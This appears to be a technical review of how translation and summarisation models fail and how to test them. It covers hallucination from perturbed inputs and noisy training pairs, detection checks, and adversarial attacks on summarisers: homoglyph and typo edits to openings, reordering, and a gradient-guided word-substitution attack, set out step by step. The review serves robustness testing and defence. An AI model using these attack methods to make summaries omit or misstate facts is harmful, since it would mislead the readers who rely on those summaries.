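If a system hallucinates on 1 in 5,000 sentences, a tester who tries 2,000 sentences has a 67% chance of seeing no hallucinations and would then conclude that the system never hallucinates. The tester needs about 15,000 sentences for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or can instead use inputs designed to provoke hallucinations.

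### Adding one word to the source

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "hallucinations" for such translations in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, along with a way to provoke them. The tester inserts one token into the source and checks whether the translation collapses. Raunak and colleagues adapted the test as follows:

1. Translate the unaltered sentence and compare the result with the reference. Continue only if an adjusted version of BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.09.
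2. Put one common token at the start of the sentence and translate it again. Do this with 30 tokens, drawn at random from the 100 most common.
3. Compare each new translation with the first one. If the score is below 0.01, count a hallucination.

The limit of 0.09 removes sentences that the model couldn't translate anyway. The limit of 0.01 requires the two translations to share almost no wording, so harmless rewording, which can halve a BLEU score, will seldom count. But the test misses a translation that keeps half of the sentence and invents the rest.

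Raunak and colleagues suspected that models collapse on sentences they have memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 pairs from a collection of 160,000. For each pair they then calculated

memorisation = average score of models trained with the pair − average score of models trained without it

If models trained on a sentence pair score 0.95 on it and models not trained on it score 0.15, its memorisation value is 0.80. The models can reproduce that translation but can't derive it from other examples. Raunak and colleagues ran the insertion test on the 100 most memorised sentences and on 100 random sentences from the rest.

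| Score used to measure memorisation | Memorised sentences that collapsed | Random sentences that collapsed | Collapses in total, memorised | Collapses in total, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match with the reference | 8 | 4 | 30 | 5 |

With chrF as the measure, 51% of the memorised sentences collapsed after at least one insertion. The link between memorisation and collapse is much weaker with exact matches, a cruder measure. The most memorised sentences were also odd, for example "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", so their form may also have contributed. All 200 sentences came from the training data of a small model, so users would not see a rate of 51%.

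### Bad pairs in the training data

Hallucinations also occur without perturbation. Developers collect much of their training text from the web with programs that match sentences to their supposed translations, and some matches are wrong. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong pairs to the 160,000 existing ones, in four patterns, and trained a model on each mixture. They checked the translations of 21 German sentences by hand.

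| Wrong pairs added | BLEU on the ordinary test set | Result for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 wrong translations | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data |
| The 21 sentences, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | 34.03 | 16 repetitive outputs |
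| The 21 sentences, each with one wrong translation repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | The wrong translation from training every time |

The model that produced 16 loops had the highest BLEU score, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary test set would have chosen it. Output copied word for word from the training data suggests that many sources in that data share one wrong translation, whereas loops suggest that one source has many wrong translations. The effects were weaker from English to German, with 3, 2 and 10 hallucinations in the three middle rows.

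Bad output can spread from one model to the next through distillation, in which developers train a new model on an existing model's translations. Raunak and colleagues had their models translate the original training sentences and used a program to estimate the number of hallucinations. The program found 41 in the original translations, 120 in those by the model without added noise, and 688 in those by the model that had learnt the 21 shared wrong translations. These are probably undercounts, since the program missed many loops.

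### Large multilingual models in 2023

Guerreiro and colleagues tested the M2M-100 family, dedicated models that translate between 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest of them. They also tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

For the perturbation test, the researchers translated sentences from English into 31 languages. They misspelt words, changed capitalisation or added a frequent token at the start of the sentence. They kept only sentences whose original versions every model had translated with a score above 9 out of 100 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works on subwords, and of those only the 20% with the highest average score. A translation that scored below 3 after the perturbation counted as a hallucination.

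They also used the detectors described below to look for hallucinations in translations of unaltered text between English and 32 languages. The table gives average hallucination rates, in per cent, for languages with small, medium and large amounts of training text.

| Model | Parameters | Altered text: little | Altered: medium | Altered: plentiful | Unaltered text: little | Unaltered: medium | Unaltered: plentiful |
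|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.33 billion | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.35 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| M2M, small | 0.42 billion | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0 | 15.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 12.53 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 11.22 | 0.03 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | unknown | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The test on altered text used only sentences the models had translated comparatively well, covered different languages and used a different detector, so its lower rates don't mean that perturbations help. Even among these sentences, a better original translation hardly reduced the risk of a collapse.

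A few languages account for much of the average hallucination rate. For the small M2M model, the median rate across language pairs with little training text was 2.9%, while the mean was 15.2%. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu. A developer therefore needs a separate rate for every language pair, in both directions. The small model's average rate was 1.8% into English and 6.2% out of English, and over 90% of wrong-language hallucinations occurred in translations out of English.

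More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and models of different sizes produced the same toxic sentences for several unrelated sources. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for such sentences in the web data behind the training set, which supports the explanation that bad training pairs cause these outputs. SMaLL100 had copied some of the sentences from its teacher model. The problem was no worse for medical text than for text from Wikipedia.

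ChatGPT sometimes wrote in the wrong language, added text, or replied that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese, but it never got stuck in a loop after a perturbation.

### Wrong languages and invented content since 2025

Liu and colleagues used eight systems to translate about 3,900 English sentences containing idioms and similar expressions, such as "spill the beans". A program identified the language of each output and marked outputs in the wrong language as invalid. The table shows the percentage of invalid outputs.

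| System | Japanese | Czech | Turkish | Spanish | German | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemmaX2 | 78.7 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 53.2 | 14.6 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| LLaMAX | 99.8 | 14.0 | 99.9 | 10 or less | 16.0 | 10 or less | 10 or less |
| Opus | 10 or less | 10 or less | 62.7 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |

The other five systems, including Google Translate, stayed at or below 10% in every language. GemmaX2 and LLaMAX are open LLM-based translators with 8 to 9 billion parameters, so their rates are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

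A failure rate of almost 100% in two languages suggests a problem with the prompt or the set-up rather than with particular sentences. Liu and colleagues translated Turkish with an Opus model that covers the whole Turkic family, which may explain the high failure rate for Turkish. The figures don't show that idioms cause wrong-language output.

Averaged over the seven languages, 46% of GemmaX2's outputs were invalid, but it still came first in Liu and colleagues' quality ranking because they left invalid outputs out of the scores. They warn that its score is not comparable with those of systems that failed less often. Such a ranking should show each system's failure rate next to its score.

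Incomplete input can also lead a model to invent content. In *Lius*, Lopo, Sari and Herwanto (2026) present a translator from Indonesian to Kupang Malay, a creole spoken in western Timor. They deleted words from a sentence threatening a punch, so that "you will get my fist" became "you my fist". The translation contained "bini", a word for "wife", although the sentence mentions no wife.

Deleting the words damaged the source's meaning, so a worse translation would not have been a fault, but adding a wife the source does not mention is. Lopo and colleagues give only this one example and do not report how often such additions occur. Deleting, shuffling and misspelling words lowered the model's average scores only slightly, so those scores would not have revealed the invented wife.

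*LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five LLMs on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language with little training text. Annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction and typically found hallucinated or inconsistent content in 15% to 17% of the translations. This definition is broader than the ones above, and the rate probably includes many partial errors.

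### Detecting the failures

No single check finds all of them.

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | The language of the output with the one requested | Invented text in the right language |
| Length ratio | The length of the output with that of the source | Invented text of normal length |
| Repeated n-grams (word sequences) | The most frequent sequence in the output with that in the source | Text that is wrong but not repetitive |
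| Quality estimation or sentence similarity | The meaning of the output with that of the source | Outputs that are only partly wrong |
| Agreement between samples | Several translations of the same sentence | Errors that the system makes every time |

The pizza sentence fails two of the simple checks. Its translation has 28 words and the source has 9, a ratio of 3.1. It also fails Guerreiro and colleagues' check for loops, which counts four-word sequences and flags an output if its most frequent sequence occurs at least two more times than the source's most frequent one. The translation contains "has been in the" three times, while no four-word sequence occurs more than once in the source. In earlier work, every output that this check flagged was a real loop.

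The sentence about the wheel of history would probably pass checks for language, repetition and length. It is in English, repeats no four-word sequence and has 21 words to the source's 14, a ratio of 1.5. Detecting it requires comparing its meaning with the source's.

One way to detect hallucinations is to turn the source and the translation into vectors with a multilingual model and measure how similar they are. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that several studies found such vectors better than COMET at detecting hallucinations. The paper's own test compares the output with the reference, and sets a threshold by shuffling the references and measuring the similarity between unrelated sentences. A tester without references could shuffle the translations against the sources instead.

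Partial inventions are harder to detect. *M²PO* (2025) plots two quality-estimation metrics against how fully a translation covers its source. It marks the range from 30 to 80 as a "Zone of Uncertainty", where partial errors are common.

A tester with white-box access can measure how much the model used the source. Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+, which estimates how much each new token depends on the source and how much on the output so far. A very low share for the source indicates a detached hallucination. ChatGPT's internals are not public, so they couldn't apply ALTI+ to it and left it out of the test on unaltered text.

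Language identification needs exceptions for words that should stay the same in translation. The smallest version of Lopo and colleagues' translator copied 23.5% of its tokens from the source and the largest copied 19.4%, but some of these were names such as "Jakarta". *Finding the Translation Switch* therefore tells its LLM judge to ignore names, brands and technical terms that a translator might keep.

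Raunak and colleagues' program also checks for identical translations of different sources, much as PatInv does. This works well on large batches and could catch the toxic sentences in Tamil. Agreement between models would be misleading in the Tamil case, because several related models produced the same wrong sentence. Researchers are still working on detection for languages with little training text, and *Fact over Fiction* (2026), for example, studies translation from Sinhala to English.

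### Replacing a bad translation or preventing it

The fix that needs the least compute is to translate a suspicious sentence again. Resampling corrected the vast majority of the hallucinations ChatGPT produced when its input was perturbed, so these errors often resulted from chance in token sampling. A service can also generate several candidates for every sentence and use quality estimation to pick the best, but this takes more compute than retranslating only the suspicious ones.

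If the system keeps failing on a sentence, the service can send it to another system. Guerreiro and colleagues tried this on sentences for which M2M models had hallucinated. Other models from the same family often repeated detached hallucinations, and switching to a larger one did not reliably help. NLLB and ChatGPT, which had different training data, did much better. NLLB generally gave the best translations for languages with little or a moderate amount of training text, while ChatGPT almost eliminated loops. A model with different training data is therefore a better fallback than one that simply has more parameters.

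Cleaning the training data addresses the cause. Raunak and colleagues recommend filtering out wrong pairs but didn't measure the effect of a filter. In their experiment, the model trained without added wrong pairs hallucinated on none of the 21 sentences, which suggests that removing such pairs could greatly reduce hallucination. A real filter would miss some wrong pairs and remove some good ones. Developers who use distillation should also filter the teacher's translations.

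A model's design and training can also reduce hallucinations. SMaLL100 hallucinated in 2.4% of translations for languages with little training text, compared with 11.2% for its much larger teacher model. It was trained on up to 100,000 sentence pairs for each language direction, so languages with the most text dominated less, and its smaller decoder probably makes it rely more on the source. Its translations were not necessarily better overall.

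For Sylheti, adding guidance about the dialect to the prompt lowered the share of faulty translations from 15–17% to 12.6–13.8%. About one translation in eight still had a fault, so the output needs checking even with this guidance.

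## Summaries that omit the main point after changes to the opening

Changing the first few sentences of a document can make a summariser leave out the main point. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) misspelt important words in the opening sentences of news stories. For BART, a 2019 neural network that developers often train for summarisation, the share of summaries that included those sentences fell from 87% to below 30%. The misspellings had little effect on GPT-3.5, Claude and Gemini, but these models usually left out an opening sentence when it was moved to the end of the article.

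These omissions are hard to notice because every statement in the summary can be true, and only someone who knows the document can tell what is missing.

### Where lead bias comes from

Lead bias is a summariser's tendency to draw on the opening sentences of a document. It comes mainly from news articles, which usually put the most important information first, a structure journalists call the inverted pyramid. A model trained on these articles and their summaries can therefore do well by repeating the opening.

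*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an older experiment in which Zhong and colleagues built a summariser that selected sentences using only their positions in the article. It scored 40.08 on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words with a reference summary. The full model, which also used the article's words, scored 41.31, so position alone was enough for 97% of the full model's score.

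Lead bias does little harm on ordinary news, but it is a problem with the minutes of a meeting that reached its decision at the end. It also makes the opening an obvious place for an attacker to make changes. Thota and Nilizadeh imagine someone who plants a false story in several news outlets and alters the text so that a fact-checking service's summaries omit the claim.

### Eleven changes to the opening

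Thota and Nilizadeh tested multi-document summarisation, in which a system writes one summary of several texts on the same subject. They used Multi-News, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries, and Multi-XScience, which is based on the abstracts of scientific papers. They trained BART, T5 and Pegasus on 2,000 examples from each collection and also tested three chatbots. The attack needs no access to the model's internals:

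1. Take the first two or three sentences of the first document.
2. Find the important words in them with TF-IDF, a formula that gives a high score to words that are frequent in this text but rare in others.
3. Keep only those words that also occur in the summary of the unaltered text.
4. Change these words, or paraphrase or move a whole sentence. One version of the attack instead moves the first document to the end.
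5. Summarise the altered text and check whether the summary still includes the altered sentences.

One seed sentence was "Anissa Weier is brought into court for a hearing last month." Deleting a letter changed "Weier" to "Weir", and deleting a word removed "court". The paraphrase was "Last month, Anissa Weier was taken to court for a hearing."

The measure of success is the exclusion rate:

exclusion = document sets whose summary lacks the altered sentences / all document sets

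The table gives the opposite, the percentage of summaries of Multi-News stories that still included the opening.

| Change to the opening | BART | T5 | Pegasus | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 83 | 83 | 93 | 91 | 95 |
| Letter inserted | 19 | 24 | 26 | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| Letter deleted | 17 | 21 | 24 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Letters swapped | 27 | 26 | 27 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
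| Letter replaced with a look-alike | 14 | 19 | 20 | 81 | 87 | 83 |
| Word deleted | 23 | 27 | 22 | 78 | 80 | 76 |
| Word replaced with a synonym | 36 | 44 | 39 | 87 | 90 | 89 |
| Word written in look-alike letters | 16 | 18 | 18 | 37 | 65 | 33 |
| Sentence paraphrased | 12–20 | 27 | 25 | 84 | 88 | 76 |
| Sentence written in look-alike letters | 12–20 | 18 | 17 | 37 | 67 | 29 |
| Sentence moved to the end | 12–20 | 15 | 12 | 29 | 35 | 16 |
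| First document moved to the end | 11 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 19 | 12 |

(BART has a range in three rows because the paper's text and its table assign the values 20, 14 and 12 to different changes.)

The three older models failed after every kind of change. The chatbots lost about two points at most after ordinary typing errors, but well over half of their summaries left out the opening when it was moved. Look-alike letters also did much more damage than typing errors, because the model processes them as different characters, even though a reader sees the same word. On the scientific abstracts, the chatbots again lost the most when the opening was moved.

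In one example, a news story opened with a request that residents of Samara, Russia, shower in pairs to save water for World Cup visitors. Thota and Nilizadeh replaced the "v" in "save" with a similar-looking Greek letter. The new summary said that the water authorities had increased supplies and that visitors were using more water. Both statements were correct, but the summary omitted the request to shower in pairs, which was the main point of the story.

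The figures for moved documents probably overstate the harm. The articles in a Multi-News set cover the same event, so when the first one goes to the end, the next one's opening may report the same news. A summary can then lose the original sentence and keep the main point. However, the older models' ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with human-written summaries, are evidence of real damage. Moving the first document lowered BART's score on Multi-News from 0.33 to 0.19 and T5's from 0.41 to 0.12. Thota and Nilizadeh give no such scores for the chatbots.

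They also don't report a control test with the same changes to later sentences. Without one, we can't tell how much of the damage from misspellings depends on lead bias and how much would come from misspelling any sentence the summary had used. In the other half of the paper, they show that someone who can alter the training summaries can make a model reverse the sentiment of its sources or write toxic text.

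A command-line tool lets other teams run similar tests. According to Robustsumm's *Attacks Against Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, the user chooses a model, one of the two collections, the number of examples and one of 11 perturbations. Despite their names, two of these differ from the paper's perturbations. "Sentence reorder" shuffles the words within a sentence, and "document reorder" shuffles the sentences within a document. A team that wants to repeat the experiment with moved openings would therefore have to write that step itself.

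### Do changes to single words matter?

Li and Liu (2023), in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)*, claim that replacing words rarely affects summarisers because these models use information from whole sentences. Their attack therefore paraphrases sentences. It deletes each sentence in turn, summarises the rest and measures how far the ROUGE score falls. It then paraphrases the 20% of sentences whose deletion lowers the score most, up to five.

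They tested the attack on Pegasus with 1,000 articles from XSum, a collection of news stories with very short summaries. The table shows how many ROUGE points Pegasus lost when it was also used to rank the sentences.

| Change to the most influential sentences | Similarity to the original sentences | Loss of ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into German and back | 75.8 | 14.3 |
| Deleted | – | 17.8 |
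| Paraphrased | 72.8 | 18.4 |

Paraphrasing did slightly more damage than deletion. A good paraphrase should do far less, since it keeps the content. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, and ROUGE also penalises a correct summary that uses the new wording. The loss may also be larger than usual because Li and Liu drew the articles from the XSum training set. Pegasus had probably seen them with their reference summaries, so its scores on the unaltered articles may have been unusually high.

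Li and Liu report no test of word replacement, so their claim about it is based only on reasoning. Thota and Nilizadeh's results contradict the claim for Pegasus, where replacing words in the opening with synonyms lowered the inclusion rate from 83% to 39%. Their results for the chatbots fit the claim better, with the rate falling by one to six points.

The two papers disagree less than it appears from these numbers. Thota and Nilizadeh replaced words that the original summary had used, which is much more likely to have an effect than replacing random words. Some of their replacements also damaged the sentence, such as "listening" for "hearing" in the sentence about the court. When they measured Pegasus with ROUGE, as Li and Liu did, synonyms lowered the score by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.14. Both papers therefore support paraphrasing whole sentences as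 the stronger test, but single-word replacements are still worth testing.

### From the opening to the middle of long documents

Research on language models has since examined every position in a text, not just the opening. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) proposed the term "position bias" for a model's overuse of any part of its input, and tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Pegasus and BART for it. Other early work found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long input. Researchers call this the "lost in the middle" effect, and a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

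The U-shape has a different explanation from lead bias. When a language model produces a token, it computes a weight, called attention, for each earlier token. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites work showing that tokens at either end of the input get high weights regardless of their meaning. A model could therefore neglect the middle of a document even if it was not trained on news.

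Newer models have largely overcome this weakness when a question tells them what to look for. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 found a planted fact every time, wherever it appeared in a million tokens, whereas Claude 2.1 had found 27% in an earlier test. But a request for a summary doesn't name the fact, so the model has to select it from everything else in the document. A model with a perfect score on the search test may still omit the main point from a summary.

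Several studies in 2025 found that summaries still underrepresented the middle of the source text. *ARC* (2025) measures how well summaries of long legal cases cover the key arguments. All models covered the beginning and end better than the middle. Human-written summaries of the same cases did not show this strong U-shaped pattern, so where the important content appears can't explain it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines which speakers a summary of a debate represents. Speaking order strongly affected the summaries from every model, and all models except GPT-5 represented early and late speakers better than those in the middle. Gemma 3 and Phi-4 left out many of the middle speakers completely.

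*PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) found stronger position bias in summaries of shorter conversations than in those of longer ones. The study compared summaries of 2,773 English and French conversations, from brief online exchanges to council meetings of over 10,000 words.

Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Lost After All* that part of the reported bias comes from how researchers measure it. Many studies trace a summary back to its source by looking for shared word pairs, which fails when the summary rephrases the text. On XSum summaries whose source sentences people had marked, 50% of the sentences found with word pairs were correct, compared with 78% of those found with a model that reads a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores their similarity.

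Using this better method, they found that language models (GPT-3.5 and open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters) drew on later material than human writers. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the average position of the material was 0.32 for people and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the models, where 0 is the start of the article and 1 is the end. When they joined two texts and swapped their order, the number of sentences that a summary drew on from the first text changed by at most 0.84, out of averages between two and six. Rahimi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for long documents, which leaves a real disagreement with the study of legal cases.

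*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also found that article order had little effect. Changing which of several news articles came first usually altered ROUGE-1 by less than 0.02. But a score averaged over whole summaries can stay almost the same when one important fact disappears.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) varied the position of important material more systematically in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They ranked the documents in each set by similarity to the reference summary, then put the most important ones first, in the middle or last. GPT-4o summarised each version, and an automatic checker scored each summary's faithfulness from 0 to 100.

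| Collection | Original order | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| ArXiv (sections of scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (sections of medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents at a time) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

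Scores were lowest for the middle position in the first two collections, but for sections of papers they were slightly higher there than elsewhere. In SummHay, where the input averages 88,000 words, the last position scored 22 points higher than the first. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end once the input is long enough. Their measure covers unsupported claims, not omissions, so a summary that ignored every document in the middle could still score 100.

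The newest models have had less testing for this problem. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) includes GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, but covers multiple-choice questions and multi-document tasks rather than summaries. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the effect also varies with the model, the task and the length of the text, so a team has to measure it on its own system.

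### A test that moves one fact

The most direct test puts the same fact in different places and counts how often the summary keeps it. Suppose a council uses a summariser for inspection reports. One report on a bridge has nine paragraphs about matters such as lighting, paint and drainage, and a tenth that reads "Engineers found cracks in the main cable. The bridge must close by 1 June." The test would go as follows:

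1. Make ten versions of the report, with the paragraph about the cable in position 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Leave the other nine paragraphs in the same order.
2. Check that the text reads naturally in every version. The paragraph must not contain phrases such as "as mentioned above", and no other paragraph may refer to the cracks.
3. Do the same with 49 other reports, each with its own key fact.
4. Summarise all 500 versions with the same prompt and length limit.
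5. Have an LLM judge check each summary for the key fact, and have people check a sample of the judge's answers.
6. Calculate recall for each position and plot it.

recall at position p = summaries that contain the fact / all summaries of versions with the fact at position p

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) provides a suitable prompt for the fifth step. The judge receives a summary and a list of key facts, answers "Yes" or "No" for each fact and gives the line of the summary that contains it. The list for the bridge report needs separate entries for the cracks and the closing date, because a summary may keep only one of them. The judge doesn't need the report, and reading it can add the judge's own position bias. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge faithfulness with the full source, changing the order of the documents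 altered its accuracy by up to 7.8 points.

These invented results show two typical curves, with recall in per cent.

| Position of the fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 96 | 84 | 66 | 54 | 48 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 55 |
| System B | 96 | 92 | 84 | 72 | 64 | 60 | 66 | 78 | 88 | 94 | 79 |

System A has lead bias, while B neglects the middle. They look equally good when tested only on reports that open with the key fact. B does better on average, but the lowest score matters more to the council, because even B would omit the closure from two out of five summaries when it is in the sixth paragraph.

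Each value rests on 50 summaries, so it has a margin of error. For a recall of 60%, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. The difference between B's values at positions 5 and 6 is therefore meaningless, but the fall from 96% to 60% is not. Summarising one report 50 times would give a similar margin on paper, but would show only how the system handles that report.

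It is not always a fault if summaries often omit a fact placed at the end of the document. News readers expect minor details there, so a person might also leave out a fact that appears in the ninth paragraph. The tester should use facts that are clearly important in themselves and ask a few people to summarise some of the versions. If these people also omit the fact when it comes late, the test text is unsuitable.

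When a summary omits the fact, asking the system about it directly helps to locate the cause. If the system correctly answers when the bridge must close, the model received the fact but didn't select it for the summary. If it can't answer, an earlier step may have cut off the end of the document. The tester should also repeat the test at the length of the longest documents in real use, because a ten-paragraph test won't reveal failures that occur only in an 80,000-word document.

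### Repairs

A developer who can retrain the model can shuffle the sections within each training document, so that position no longer predicts importance. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) tests this on models that answer a query with a summary and cite passages as evidence. Before retraining, all of them took too little evidence from the middle of documents. Training on documents in their normal order produced more evidence but barely changed this bias. Shuffling could reduce the bias, but it produced worse citations and evidence than normal-order training did. Shuffling suits reports with independent sections better than stories or legal arguments, where one part depends on another.

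Another repair is to summarise each part separately and then merge the results, so that every part can influence the final summary. The evidence for this is mixed. In the parliamentary study, summarising in stages reduced the effect of speaking order, but Wan and colleagues tried several such methods with GPT-4o, and all produced less faithful summaries than a single ordinary prompt. In one method, the model updated a running summary after each document, and the result tended to reflect only the first or the last document.

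The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. Merging partial summaries can include more speakers and still introduce errors, because the model no longer sees the original text. Teams that use merging should measure faithfulness as well as recall. Merging can also drop a fact that a partial summary had kept, which testers can detect by storing the partial summaries.

Changing the prompt is the easiest fix, but it is unreliable. In the parliamentary study, the prompting strategy had no significant effect. Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the documents in the middle, which made summaries more faithful to those documents in two collections. For medical papers, however, summaries were more faithful to the middle documents when the prompt told GPT-4o to focus on the top documents than when it told GPT-4o to focus on the middle ones.

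A checklist of required facts works regardless of where a fact appears. For the inspection reports, it might include any closure, its date and the reason. A program first finds these facts in the source, then checks the summary for each one and either adds what is missing or sends the summary to a person. *OmitEHR* (2026) uses a similar idea for hospital records, where no fixed list would cover every patient. It learns from clinicians' past summaries how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record. It separately rates whether the new summary leaves out the sentence's content, reflects it indirectly or states it directly. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover counts as an omission. The user can set a budget to balance the number of omissions found against the cost and the time needed for review.

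Checking a summary for a given fact is difficult. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one chosen fact in the source and measures how strongly the summary depends on it. The method was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with the fact present in only one summary of each pair. After correction for the effect of rewording alone, it scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such automatic checks can help to choose which summaries a person should read first, but for a fact such as a bridge closure, it is safer to copy the sentence from the report into every summary.

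## Summaries that state wrong facts: altered words, swapped names and Apple's news notifications

A summary can cover the right story and still state something false. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Apple's notification summaries falsely reported that a murder suspect had shot himself and that a darts player had won a final he had not yet played. Nobody had tampered with the original news alerts, but in laboratory tests on older summarisers, researchers produced similar errors by replacing a single word or changing a person's name in the input. Retraining reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

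### Replacing the words a summary depends on

Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, present SummAttacker, a white-box attack built around BART. It works as follows:

1. Summarise the text and record how much attention each source token gets at each step. Choose the word that contains the token with the highest value, but skip names of people and places, because changing those would change the facts.
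2. Have BART predict which words could stand in the same position. Keep the ten most likely, without antonyms or function words such as "the".
3. Use the gradient to pick the candidate that should do the most damage.

The third step scores each candidate by direction:

score = cos(vector of new word − vector of old word, −g)

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct summary, so −g points in the direction that makes that summary less likely. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on the size of the change, so (0.4, −0.1) gets the same score as (0.04, −0.01). Only the shortlist from the second step keeps the new word close in meaning to the old one.

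These are three of the failures Chen and colleagues found in BART's news summaries. A typing error caused the first, and replaced words caused the other two.

| Change in the article | Summary before | Summary after |
|---|---|---|
| "conference" became "confecence" | EU and Mediterranean nations meet for their first conference on cooperation | Ministers meet in Greece |
| "attorney" became "barrister" | Defendant removed from court after rejecting defence attorneys | Defendant removed after rejecting "defense barris" |
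| "government" became "party" | Obama says voters should back his economic policies | Obama urges voters to back "gop economic policies" |

In the third summary, Obama campaigns for the Republicans, his opponents. The error is probably because "party" and "gop" occurred together six times as often as "government" and "gop" in the training data. Rare words also seem to make summaries worse. In 50 cases where the summary got worse, the replacement words were on average a quarter as frequent as the originals.

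Chen and colleagues ran the attack on BART and three other summarisers, two of which (R3F and SSTIA) were built with methods meant to make models more robust. They changed one word in each Gigaword news text (70 words on average) and 5% of the tokens in CNN and Daily Mail articles (700 words on average). On Gigaword, SSTIA's ROUGE-1 score fell by 4.0 points to 36.6. On the longer articles, R3F's average ROUGE score fell by 7.3 points.

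One changed word in a short text therefore did more than half as much damage as roughly 35 changed words in a long one. The comparison is rough because the two losses come from different models and slightly different scores. However, Chen and colleagues also conclude that short texts are more vulnerable. A long article usually repeats its main facts, so the model can recover them from other parts of the text.

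Because ROUGE counts shared words and not facts, these losses do not reveal how many summaries became false.

To test ordinary noise, the researchers inserted real misspellings from Belinkov and Bisk's list into Gigaword. BART's and SSTIA's scores fell clearly on every metric as the share of misspelt words rose, though the paper shows these losses only in a graph. One heavily misspelt article reported the "dieth" of football fans in a stampede in Zambia. In SSTIA's summary, the fans were injured rather than killed.

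### Training on altered words and altered internal vectors

The repair, called DASum, retrains BART with changes in two places. One is the encoder, which receives articles altered by SummAttacker, along with some natural misspellings, while the model is still trained to produce the original summary.

Secondly, the training blurs what the decoder receives. A decoder in training normally gets the correct previous words of the summary. DASum also gives it averages of word vectors, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If the model considers "attorney" 70% likely and "lawyer" 30%, the blurred input is 0.7 times the vector of "attorney" plus 0.3 times that of "lawyer". At a randomly chosen layer of the decoder, the training then mixes the internal vectors that result from the two inputs:

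mixed = 0.7 × vectors from the correct words + 0.3 × vectors from the blurred words

This imitates what happens under attack. In 20 examples, the average distance between BART's internal vectors for original and altered articles grew from 1.8 in the first decoder layer to 2.5 in the last. After the repair, the last-layer distance was 1.9. The training also penalises the model for predicting different words from the original and altered versions.

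The table shows scores on attacked text. QuestEval checks facts by testing whether the summary and the article give the same answers to questions.

| Model | Gigaword: ROUGE-1 | Gigaword: QuestEval | CNN and Daily Mail: ROUGE-1 | CNN and Daily Mail: QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 | 22.37 | 36.45 | 19.76 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 | 23.76 | 37.49 | 20.21 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 28.17 | 42.17 | 27.14 |

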